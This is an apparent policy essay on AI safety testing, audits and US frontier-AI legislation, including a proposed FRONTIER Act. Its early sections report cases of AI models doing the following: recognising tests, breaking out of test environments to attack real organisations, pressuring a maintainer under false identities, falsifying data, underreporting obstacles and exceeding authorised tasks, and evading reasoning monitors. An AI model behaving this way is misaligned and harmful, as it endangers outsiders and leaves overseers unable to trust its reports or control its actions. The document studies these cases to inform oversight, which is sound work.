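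Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing time, the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way. The true rate of awareness could be higher, because these percentages count only what the model wrote down and OpenAI found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol can.

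One remedy is to build tests from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each earlier conversation as it was, and had Astra and Sol each produce the next step. An automated monitor found serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these runs, far less often than in Apollo's. When OpenAI removed every case where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. This is fairly good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol on OpenAI's coding work. It is weaker evidence about other customers, whose tasks differ, and it relies on a monitor that judged the models by reading their reasoning.

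Models' awareness of being tested seems to be growing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of it than in GPT-6 Astra. He expects future versions to recognise tests every time unless OpenAI changes course, though a rise between two models is too little evidence for so strong a forecast.

A model that recognizes a test can also look more dangerous than it is. In AISI's simulation, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes spotted real inaccuracies. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that nobody could be hurt, the 29.2% would overstate the danger. But a model that attacks only what it believes to be fake is not safe if it can be mistaken, and models do make this mistake. In one set of incidents, Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet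 access, when a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

### Harm before any release

A test just before launch cannot prevent damage that happens earlier. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Two models under test were involved, neither of them GPT-6 Astra, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release played the main part, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. A law requiring an audit before each public release would not have applied to that model.

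OpenAI paused some development for two weeks and then moved its checks earlier. In its account of preparing Astra for release, OpenAI wrote that safeguards for a model this capable had to cover development as well as deployment. Its staff could not use Astra widely as a coding agent until the model had passed an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model respects the limits people set for it, and gone through a period of restricted use. OpenAI imposed this requirement for internal deployment on itself and could remove it.

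Even an internal check can come too late, because a model can cause problems during training. In September, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions during a training run. OpenAI stopped the run and temporarily halted similar work with its most capable systems. The model is still changing during training, so an auditor has no finished product to examine. The useful questions at that stage are about the company: whether it has sealed the training environment, who watches the agents, and how quickly someone can shut them down.

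Outside testers have also had accidents. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that it ran 122 times in July 2026, using seven models. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters to measure what a capable attacker could achieve. In ten runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations, 19 times in all. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

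AISI accepts part of the blame. Its instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet, which OpenAI also notes in its own account. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going out of bounds. That doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI admits it should have reconsidered open internet access sooner as models improved. At least one other outside tester had similar cases. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covered reports from two testers on 4 August, including some successful attempts to compromise other organisations' systems.

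As these accidents show, a test on the real internet can hurt outsiders, but a sealed simulation is easier for a model to recognise. AISI based its September simulation on recent real attacks, which let it study a known failure hundreds of times without endangering anyone. That method works only for failures that have already happened, and AISI calls finding new ones an urgent and unsolved technical problem.

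### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss a failure that happens rarely. Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of runs, and that the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the next. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at the usual 95% level, set this chance equal to 5%:

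(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |

The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero. But 100 clean runs can't rule out a model that fails once in every 34 uses. Even 3,000 clean runs can't rule out a thousand failures per million uses, a rate that would be tolerable for badly formatted spreadsheets but not for break-ins at hospitals.

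In Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, a rate of 0.17%. If that is the true rate, a tester with only 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. With 3,000 runs, the tester would have expected about five cases and had a less than 1% chance of seeing none. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs of the same task, so a small test was enough to expose the problem. Apollo also ran 20,000 trials in which the instructions explained what harm bad data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. The third row of the table applies to that result, but only for that task and those instructions.

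The calculation assumes that runs are independent, but in AI tests they often are not. If 3,000 clean runs consist of 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and the scenario largely determines whether the model fails, the tester has only about 30 independent observations. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 10% of scenarios, a hundred times higher than the bound from 3,000 independent runs. Test recognition causes a similar problem, since a model that recognizes a scenario as a test once will probably do so again.

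Runs can also affect one another directly. In AISI's July exercise, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left accounts and materials that later agents found and used. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained line of activity. Dividing ten runs by 122 therefore gives a poor estimate of how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere, and AISI does not claim to know that rate.

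### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Testing can still change what a company does. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that on 28 September OpenAI dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

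The tests worked here because they compared two models. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which neither OpenAI nor the press named. A company can see that a new model has got worse without knowing its exact failure rate in ordinary use. The finding isn't weakened much if the model can recognize tests, because a model that behaves better when it suspects a test would tend to hide a decline. The tests also exposed a trade-off. Digital Trends explained that the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task, and that OpenAI has found it hard to train a model to push through obstacles while staying within its limits.

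The decision had a commercial cost, and OpenAI announced it the day before its developer conference. It shows that companies don't always ignore their own safety tests. But OpenAI made the decision voluntarily, using its own standard and tests that outsiders can't check. The company later released another version, which it presented in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to the system card, as thezvi quotes it, this model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. It may well be milder, but outsiders would need the results for both models to tell, which an auditor could request.

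### What continuing checks add

A pre-release test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, misbehaves under particular conditions, or is worse than its predecessor. It can't show that the model lacks an ability or will behave well in situations nobody tried, and it comes too late to prevent accidents during training. Continuing checks fill some of these gaps because they can begin before the model is finished and, after release, cover far more cases than any test. A failure that happens once in 100,000 uses would probably not appear in a test of 3,000 runs, but someone looking for it in a million real uses should find about ten cases.

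While monitoring its own staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because a company that notices clumsy misconduct would probably notice worse. If a later model showed much less misconduct, METR would need to determine whether it had improved or had learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot settle this, because the answer requires deep access to the company's internal systems. An auditor would need to see how the model changed during training and what the monitors recorded, which is closer to the long-term access of the higher assurance levels than to a few days with a finished model.

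Monitoring has to be fast as well as thorough. AISI's agents were active from 25 July, but its staff discovered them only on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. The staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI is now introducing monitors that track each evaluation as it happens and can block out-of-bounds actions. OpenAI has gone further in one respect. Since Astra's launch, it has monitored all external use in which the model operates tools, as well as its own internal use.

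The monitors have weaknesses too. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed, could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. In at least some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In most of these cases OpenAI had told the model to hide, and it has no evidence that Astra does so on a large scale without being told to. Still, an auditor who relied on a company's monitors would have to test them, for instance by planting known misbehaviour and counting how much they catch. AISI already has a team that attacks frontier developers' internal monitors to find out where they fail.

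## Who proposed it in Washington before 2026?

In 2023 the best-known advocates of outside audits in Washington wanted them as part of a licensing system. A company would have needed the government's permission to build or release a powerful model, and auditors would have helped check whether it met the conditions. None of these plans became law. The FRONTIER Act of 2026 would license the auditors instead of the AI companies.

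### Sam Altman's testimony

On 16 May 2023 Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked witnesses before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee what rules they would make for AI if they were in charge. Sam Altman proposed three, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. A new government agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass specific tests before deployment, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape. Independent experts would also audit models against the safety standards, so that the public did not have to rely on the company or the agency alone.

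Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, favoured licensing. He compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can just decide to build a plant, and thought companies would behave better if an agency could put them out of business. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, wanted a review like the Food and Drug Administration's, in which a company would have to show qualified outsiders that a model's benefits outweighed its harms. The FRONTIER Act has auditors apply a similar test.

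Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency. She wanted existing regulators to set rules for particular uses of AI, though she accepted that some tools might need a licence. Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, thought rules for particular uses might miss a lot, because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. She also could not picture a licensing scheme for so vast a technology. Altman replied that he wanted licences for much more capable systems in the future, not for the models of 2023, so the requirement would not have applied to OpenAI's models at the time.

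Fortune (2025) reported that by May 2025 he was asking Congress for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and contrasted this with his earlier call for a federal agency to license and audit models.

### The 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made a more careful case. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, a law firm and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. One was Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, who later led the work on AI Assurance Levels. The paper notes that not every author endorsed every claim.

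The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" argued that ordinary product regulation would struggle with frontier models for three reasons. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model after release, and a model can spread quickly once someone steals, copies or publishes it. The paper proposed that governments support the development of safety standards, require companies to register and report what they are building, and find ways to make them comply with the standards. Regulators could audit companies directly or have third parties do it.

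Anderljung and colleagues' strictest option for compliance was to require a licence for deployment. They also considered licences for development, because of the risks of theft and internal use before release. They pointed out that the United States already regulates experimental aircraft and research on dangerous pathogens during development. The accidents inside AI companies in 2026 make this argument look stronger than it did at the time.

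But they did not recommend licensing the AI models of 2023. They thought licensing could burden developers out of proportion to the risk, and would be justified only for the most dangerous activities, and only if other rules seemed inadequate. They also warned that regulation could entrench the largest companies, and that an agency without enough expertise might end up serving the industry it was supposed to control. These warnings should be taken seriously, particularly because several authors worked for companies that could easily afford a licence.

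The paper recommended that outsiders examine models, particularly before deployment, whether or not the government required licences. It called for much the same expertise, access and time as Brundage and colleagues later did, and warned that a shallow audit could give false assurance. The results would affect whether and how a model was released. A model with no severe risks could be released without special restrictions, one with some safe uses might go only to vetted customers, and one whose severe risks the developer could not control should stay unreleased.

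The paper cites a survey in which 98% of 51 experts agreed that leading AI companies should commission outside audits and red-teaming. The sample was small, and experts who think companies should do this may not want a law requiring it. The paper leaves Congress to decide which agency should be in charge, and it acknowledges that its definition of a frontier model is too imprecise for a law.

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

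In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published an outline for a law. Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee that had heard from Altman, and Hawley was its senior Republican. Their outline, as quoted in DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023), would have an independent oversight body license companies developing "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. This was stricter than Altman's proposal because it named a model already on sale.

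According to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*, the body would have had authority to conduct audits. Infradapt's *Senators Call for Government Oversight and Licensing of ChatGPT-Level AI* (2023) said that companies seeking a licence would also have had to test their models before deployment. The auditor would thus have been a public body with power over the company's licence, which would have put it in a much stronger position than a private auditor paid by the company.

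The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University lists the outline's aims besides licensing as legal accountability for harm, national security and international competition, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. That breadth gave many people something to like, but it also meant a bill would have to settle several separate disputes at once.

The subcommittee held a hearing on the outline on 12 September. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The outline was not a bill, but the two senators introduced a bill on AI evaluation in 2025.

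### Biden's Executive Order 14110

President Biden went further on reporting than Congress had. His Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 required companies developing models that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health to notify the government when they trained them and to share the results of all their red-team safety tests. The initial threshold was 10^26 operations, which later appeared in the FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report to the government.

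A president normally needs a statute to impose duties on private companies. The law firm Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) explains that Biden based the order on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Covington describes the order as requiring red-teaming as well as reports, while the White House's summary mentioned only the duties to notify the government and share results. Under either reading, the order did not make companies wait for approval before releasing a model or hire an outside auditor, so the government would mainly have learned what the companies' own tests had found.

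The order (Federal Register, 2023) also covered models whose weights anyone can download. It stated that users could remove the safeguards from such models, and directed the Commerce Department to consult the public and recommend policies. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended criteria for deciding which models should undergo testing before developers made the weights widely available. It wanted the results published as far as possible. Testing before release is especially important for these models because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already copied.

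President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. This ended the requirement to report training runs and test results, though companies could still test their models and share the results voluntarily. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so a later president could try to use it again.

### The testing agreements of 2024

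In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a new office within NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It could test the models and suggest improvements. That autumn it and its British counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

Unlike Biden's reporting rules, these agreements let the government's own staff run tests and compare the results with the company's. But the institute needed the companies' consent, as CAISI does today.

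The agreements did not depend on the reporting duty, so revoking the order did not automatically end them. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI, and its voluntary testing has continued after the mandatory reporting ended.

### The Romney group's plan and bill

Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island) and Angus King (I-Maine) proposed the Senate's most developed plan in 2024 for requiring AI models to pass a check before release. They set it out in a letter of 16 April to the four senators leading the chamber's work on AI (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024). They wanted a permanent law to guard against extreme risks and took their compute threshold from President Biden's executive order.

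The leadership group's report that May disappointed them. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) said the report had largely avoided threats to human survival, and quoted Romney complaining that the United States had taken no regulatory action on such dangers. His group kept working on its own plan. On 19 December Romney introduced S. 5616, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), with Reed, Moran, King and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, as cosponsors.

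The plan changed considerably between April and December:

| | April plan | December bill |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations, and either general-purpose or intended for biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear work | Much the same, but only if accessible to users in the United States |
| Risks | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear | The same, plus radiological |
| Agency | Four options, including the Commerce Department and a new agency | A new AI Safety Review Office within the Commerce Department |
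| Before training | Notify the agency | No notice, but safety and security standards apply during development |
| Before release | Pass an evaluation and obtain a licence | Take a test designed by the office and submit the results |
| Power to stop a release | Refuse or restrict a licence | Prohibit deployment after a review |
| Penalties | None specified | Fines of up to $1 million a day, and up to ten years in prison for knowingly deploying a prohibited model |

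The April plan had several grades of licence, so a low-risk model might be licensed for open release and a more dangerous one only for vetted customers. The December bill had no licences. Moran said the group wrote it after feedback from the technology industry, government and others, which may explain the change.

Under the bill, a developer would run the government's test itself and send in the results. Senator Maggie Hassan's office called this a "take-home test" in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The head of the reviewing office, a Senate-confirmed under secretary, could then open a review lasting up to 90 days and ask for more material. If the safeguards were inadequate, the under secretary could prohibit deployment. The developer could ask for another review, also within 90 days, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who would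 have 90 days to decide. The process could take about nine months if the developer used both routes.

Hassan's office also said there would be a presumption of approval. The bill does not use that phrase, but a developer could release a model without a positive decision. The bill does not clearly require the developer to wait out the 90 days. It requires a test and written notice before deployment, and forbids deployment of a model that the reviewing office has prohibited. It lets the Secretary set timelines by regulation, which could have included a waiting period. Without one, a company might have given notice and released its model before the reviewing office finished reading the results.

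The office would have compared what people could do with the model to what they could already do without it. If someone could make a chemical weapon just as easily from public textbooks, for example, the model's help would count for little. This is a sensible way to avoid blaming AI for information available elsewhere, but the bill did not require an independent auditor to check whether the developer had run the test honestly.

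The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, had criticised the April plan for concentrating on misuse. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) urged the senators to include systems that their developers could not control, which might cause a catastrophe even when well-meaning people used them. The December bill did not add loss of control as a separate risk. It also left out models that users in the United States could not access, so it might not have covered the internal research model that played the main part in the Hugging Face break-in.

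The bill was introduced two weeks before that Congress ended, too late to get far, and Romney was leaving the Senate. He had presented it as a starting point for Congress and the incoming administration. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, and AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* lists no action after its introduction. California's legislature had passed a bill that included audits, SB 1047, that year, but the governor vetoed it.

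The Trump administration moved away from Romney's approach with its June 2026 order on AI, which explicitly ruled out licensing and preclearance, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The FRONTIER Act shares some features with the Romney bill, including the compute threshold, a central role for the Commerce Department and a federal power to intervene. These similarities don't prove that its drafters borrowed from Romney, and the act omits his most important requirement, a government-designed test before every frontier model's release.

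## What would the FRONTIER Act require?

The FRONTIER Act would make every frontier developer publish basic facts about its models and report serious incidents. Larger companies would also need a yearly audit, and the largest would need continuing assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor with a government licence. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model in an emergency, and states would lose most of their power to write similar rules. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill, according to LegiScan.

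Much of the bill depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that people could not get from public sources;
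- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Because the harm has to come from a single incident, the definition leaves out damage that builds up slowly. It would not cover a chatbot that encouraged self-harm in hundreds of separate conversations.

### Three classes of developer

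| Class | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | The same, plus more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; register; report every three months on risks from internal use |
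| Very large frontier developer | The same, but with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed IVO |

Revenue and spending are totals for the previous 36 months and include those of a company's affiliates. Each class also has the duties of the classes above it in the table.

Three invented companies, all of which have trained models above the computing threshold, illustrate how the classes work. Over three years, Dunmore earned $60 billion and spent $90 billion on AI, so it counts as very large. Portway earned $900 million and spent $4 billion, so it counts as large. Larkfield spent $14 billion on research but has nothing to sell yet, so it falls into the lowest class. A company must pass both the revenue and the spending thresholds to enter a higher class.

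Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who wants Congress to pass the bill, calls this a loophole. He would count a company as very large if it met either threshold. The gap also affects transparency reports, which have to cover catastrophic-risk assessments only if the company made them under its safety framework. Larkfield would not need a framework, so it could publish a valid report that lists the model's languages and intended uses but leaves out catastrophic risk.

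Under the FRONTIER Act, all three companies would have to report four kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorised access to model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The bill does not define "loss of control", but a model that broke out of a test environment would probably qualify. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, made that connection when the sponsors introduced the bill, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face break-in. She said in a statement published by Representative Lori Trahan's office that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The Commerce Department would receive the reports quickly, but they would be confidential. Congress would receive only a yearly summary with the companies' names removed.

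### Two kinds of audit

Portway and Dunmore would have to hire a compliance auditor within a year of enactment and every year after. The auditor would need relevant experience but no licence. It would check whether the company had substantially followed its own safety framework, explain any material departures, and assess the company's internal controls. The company would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

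A compliance audit is only as demanding as the company's own framework, but the FRONTIER Act would give that framework more force than it has today. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements, and a company that broke its framework would violate federal law. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation.

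Dunmore would also need an IVO to decide whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and repairs passed the bill's test, which weighs expected benefits against catastrophic risk. The IVO would have to consider both Dunmore's internal use of its models and their release.

The Under Secretary would license the IVOs. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep its methods up to date. To grant a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or relied on obsolete methods. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless the IVO had reported the weakness and the company had not made the recommended repairs. This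 gives IVOs a strong reason to report problems, and perhaps to report so many trivial ones that the important ones are hard to find.

An IVO would report at least every six months. Suppose Dunmore's IVO delivers a report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, on 1 March. Dunmore has until 15 March to tell the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommendations, and the IVO has until 22 March to give its opinion of that answer. By 31 March, Dunmore must send the Under Secretary its own account, with the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted version of the original report. Federal and participating state officials could ask the Under Secretary to review any redaction they think is excessive.

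Dunmore could face fines for refusing access or misrepresenting the findings in its account. The bill does not generally require a company to carry out the IVO's recommendations, but it does require the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. An IVO's power over a company that disagreed with it would depend heavily on those rules.

The conflict-of-interest rules are uneven. A compliance auditor and its client may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The bill does not expressly stop the auditor from selling consulting to the same client, the practice that compromised Arthur Andersen at Enron. For IVOs, the Under Secretary would write the rules, including requirements to disclose funding. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report each year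 on whether IVOs were independent in practice. But the company would still choose its own IVO. People harmed by a model could sue the IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, so the threat of losing its licence would have to provide most of the deterrence that lawsuits provide in other kinds of auditing.

The Act would not require an audit before a release. Dunmore would have to write and publish its own transparency report by launch day. Its IVO could ask for access at any time, so it might well see the model before launch. If the IVO decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report this. The Under Secretary could also demand an extra assessment, but none of these steps would delay the launch.

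A future Under Secretary might try to use regulation to add a requirement that companies must meet before releasing a model. Every framework must describe how the company uses a third party to assess risk, and the minimum requirements for frameworks must cover this, so an official could argue that the assessment should come before release. The text does not clearly authorise this, and a company would probably challenge it in court.

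### The Commerce Secretary's emergency power

The emergency power is the only part of the FRONTIER Act that expressly lets the government stop a release. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would apply to developers of every size, including Larkfield.

The Secretary could use this power only when there is an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". A Secretary could read this narrowly, as a disaster about to happen, or broadly, as a serious risk that exists now even if any disaster is years away. Under the broad reading, the power could apply to a model simply because it was too dangerous to release.

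The process has two stages. First, the Secretary issues a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. Before issuing it, the Secretary must normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if there is no time. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time.

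Suppose Dunmore receives a provisional order. It has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. If both take the full time, the decision comes on day 40, and the Secretary has five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The Secretary bears the burden of proof at the hearing, but also runs it or picks the officer who does.

No court could review the provisional order before a final order was issued, except on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose the use of its best model for about six weeks before a judge considered whether the evidence was good enough. Once the order was final, the federal district court in Washington, D.C. could set it aside if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Judges usually defer to officials under this standard, so it would not be enough for the company to show that experts disagreed.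 The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

A company that violated an order could face a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and, normally, later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Without that rule, a company could get around an order by training a near-copy.

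The bill would make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from improvised bans. It would also make the country depend on one cabinet member's judgment, though a president could dismiss a Secretary who refused to act.

The Secretary could act only on dangers that somebody had noticed. Only very large developers would have an IVO with a duty to alert the Secretary. For other companies, the Under Secretary would have to review incident reports but would have no express duty to pass on alarming ones. The bill also gives the department no power to subpoena a company's records. If Larkfield trained a dangerous model, the government would mostly have to rely on the company to report it.

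### From the Great American AI Act to a narrower bill

The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft from which the bill came, ran to 269 pages and also covered fraud, cybersecurity, education and work. Its rules for frontier developers differed from the later bill's in several ways:

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licensed auditor | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Very large frontier developers |
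| Audit frequency | Every six months | At least every six months by an IVO; yearly for compliance |
| Who licenses auditors | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Funding for CAISI | $300 million over three years | None |
| State laws displaced | Laws on the development of AI models | Laws on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting |
| Duration of the limit on states | Three years, unless Congress renewed it | No end date |

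Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) gives a funding figure for the draft that is ten times CAISI's current yearly budget. The July bill does not mention CAISI or authorise any money for the new Under Secretary's office, and registration fees would pay only for running the register. The lack of funding is a serious omission because a regulator needs skilled staff to judge auditors' technical plans, though Congress could provide the money separately.

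The three-year freeze on state laws drew most of the criticism. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" (Roll Call, 2026) and argued that states had protected the public while Congress stalled. More than 200 state legislators from both parties asked Congress to remove the freeze (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026). The co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Two industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft.

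According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte and Trahan responded by splitting the draft into 11 bills, because a single bill might have had to pass through as many as eight House committees. The frontier rules became the FRONTIER Act, with a narrower limit on state laws and the new emergency power.

The changes won over some critics. King quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had called the draft "net-negative as written" but called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, went from opposing the draft to backing the bill, and attributes the shift to the narrower preemption.

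But the narrower bill, H.R. 9925, dropped an expiry date that critics might have wanted to keep. Under the June draft, both the freeze and the federal audit duties would have expired after three years, and Congress would have had to reconsider them. The bill's limit on states is permanent. People still confuse the bill with the draft. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, criticised a three-year preemption provision in the "Frontier AI Act" at a debate on 1 December 2026. That provision was in the June draft.

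### What section 9(b) would do to state laws

Section 9(b), the bill's preemption clause, would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" laws on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. States would keep their powers over consumer protection and minors. They could also still regulate the businesses and people who use AI, set rules for their own purchases, and pass general laws that don't single out AI developers.

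The word "new" could cause a dispute over whether the clause covers existing state laws. King describes the clause as taking precedence over new state laws, which might suggest that older ones would survive. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill says the clause is aimed at closely related state laws and names those of California, New York and Illinois, all of which already exist. The ban on enforcing laws, as well as adopting them, supports the sponsors' reading, but the sponsors could prevent a lawsuit by removing "new".

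The clause also reaches further than the federal duties, which apply only to developers of frontier models. Section 9 covers anyone who builds or owns an AI model of any size. If a company trained a specialised biology model with a tenth of the threshold computation and it turned out to be dangerous, the FRONTIER Act would not require an audit, and a state could not require one. Displacing state rules is harder to defend in cases like this, where no federal rule replaces them.

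Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed some changes from the draft but kept three objections. It said the limit on states would start immediately while the market for licensed auditors took years to develop, that the limit had no end date, and that loose drafting might affect laws protecting patients and consumers from unsafe AI.

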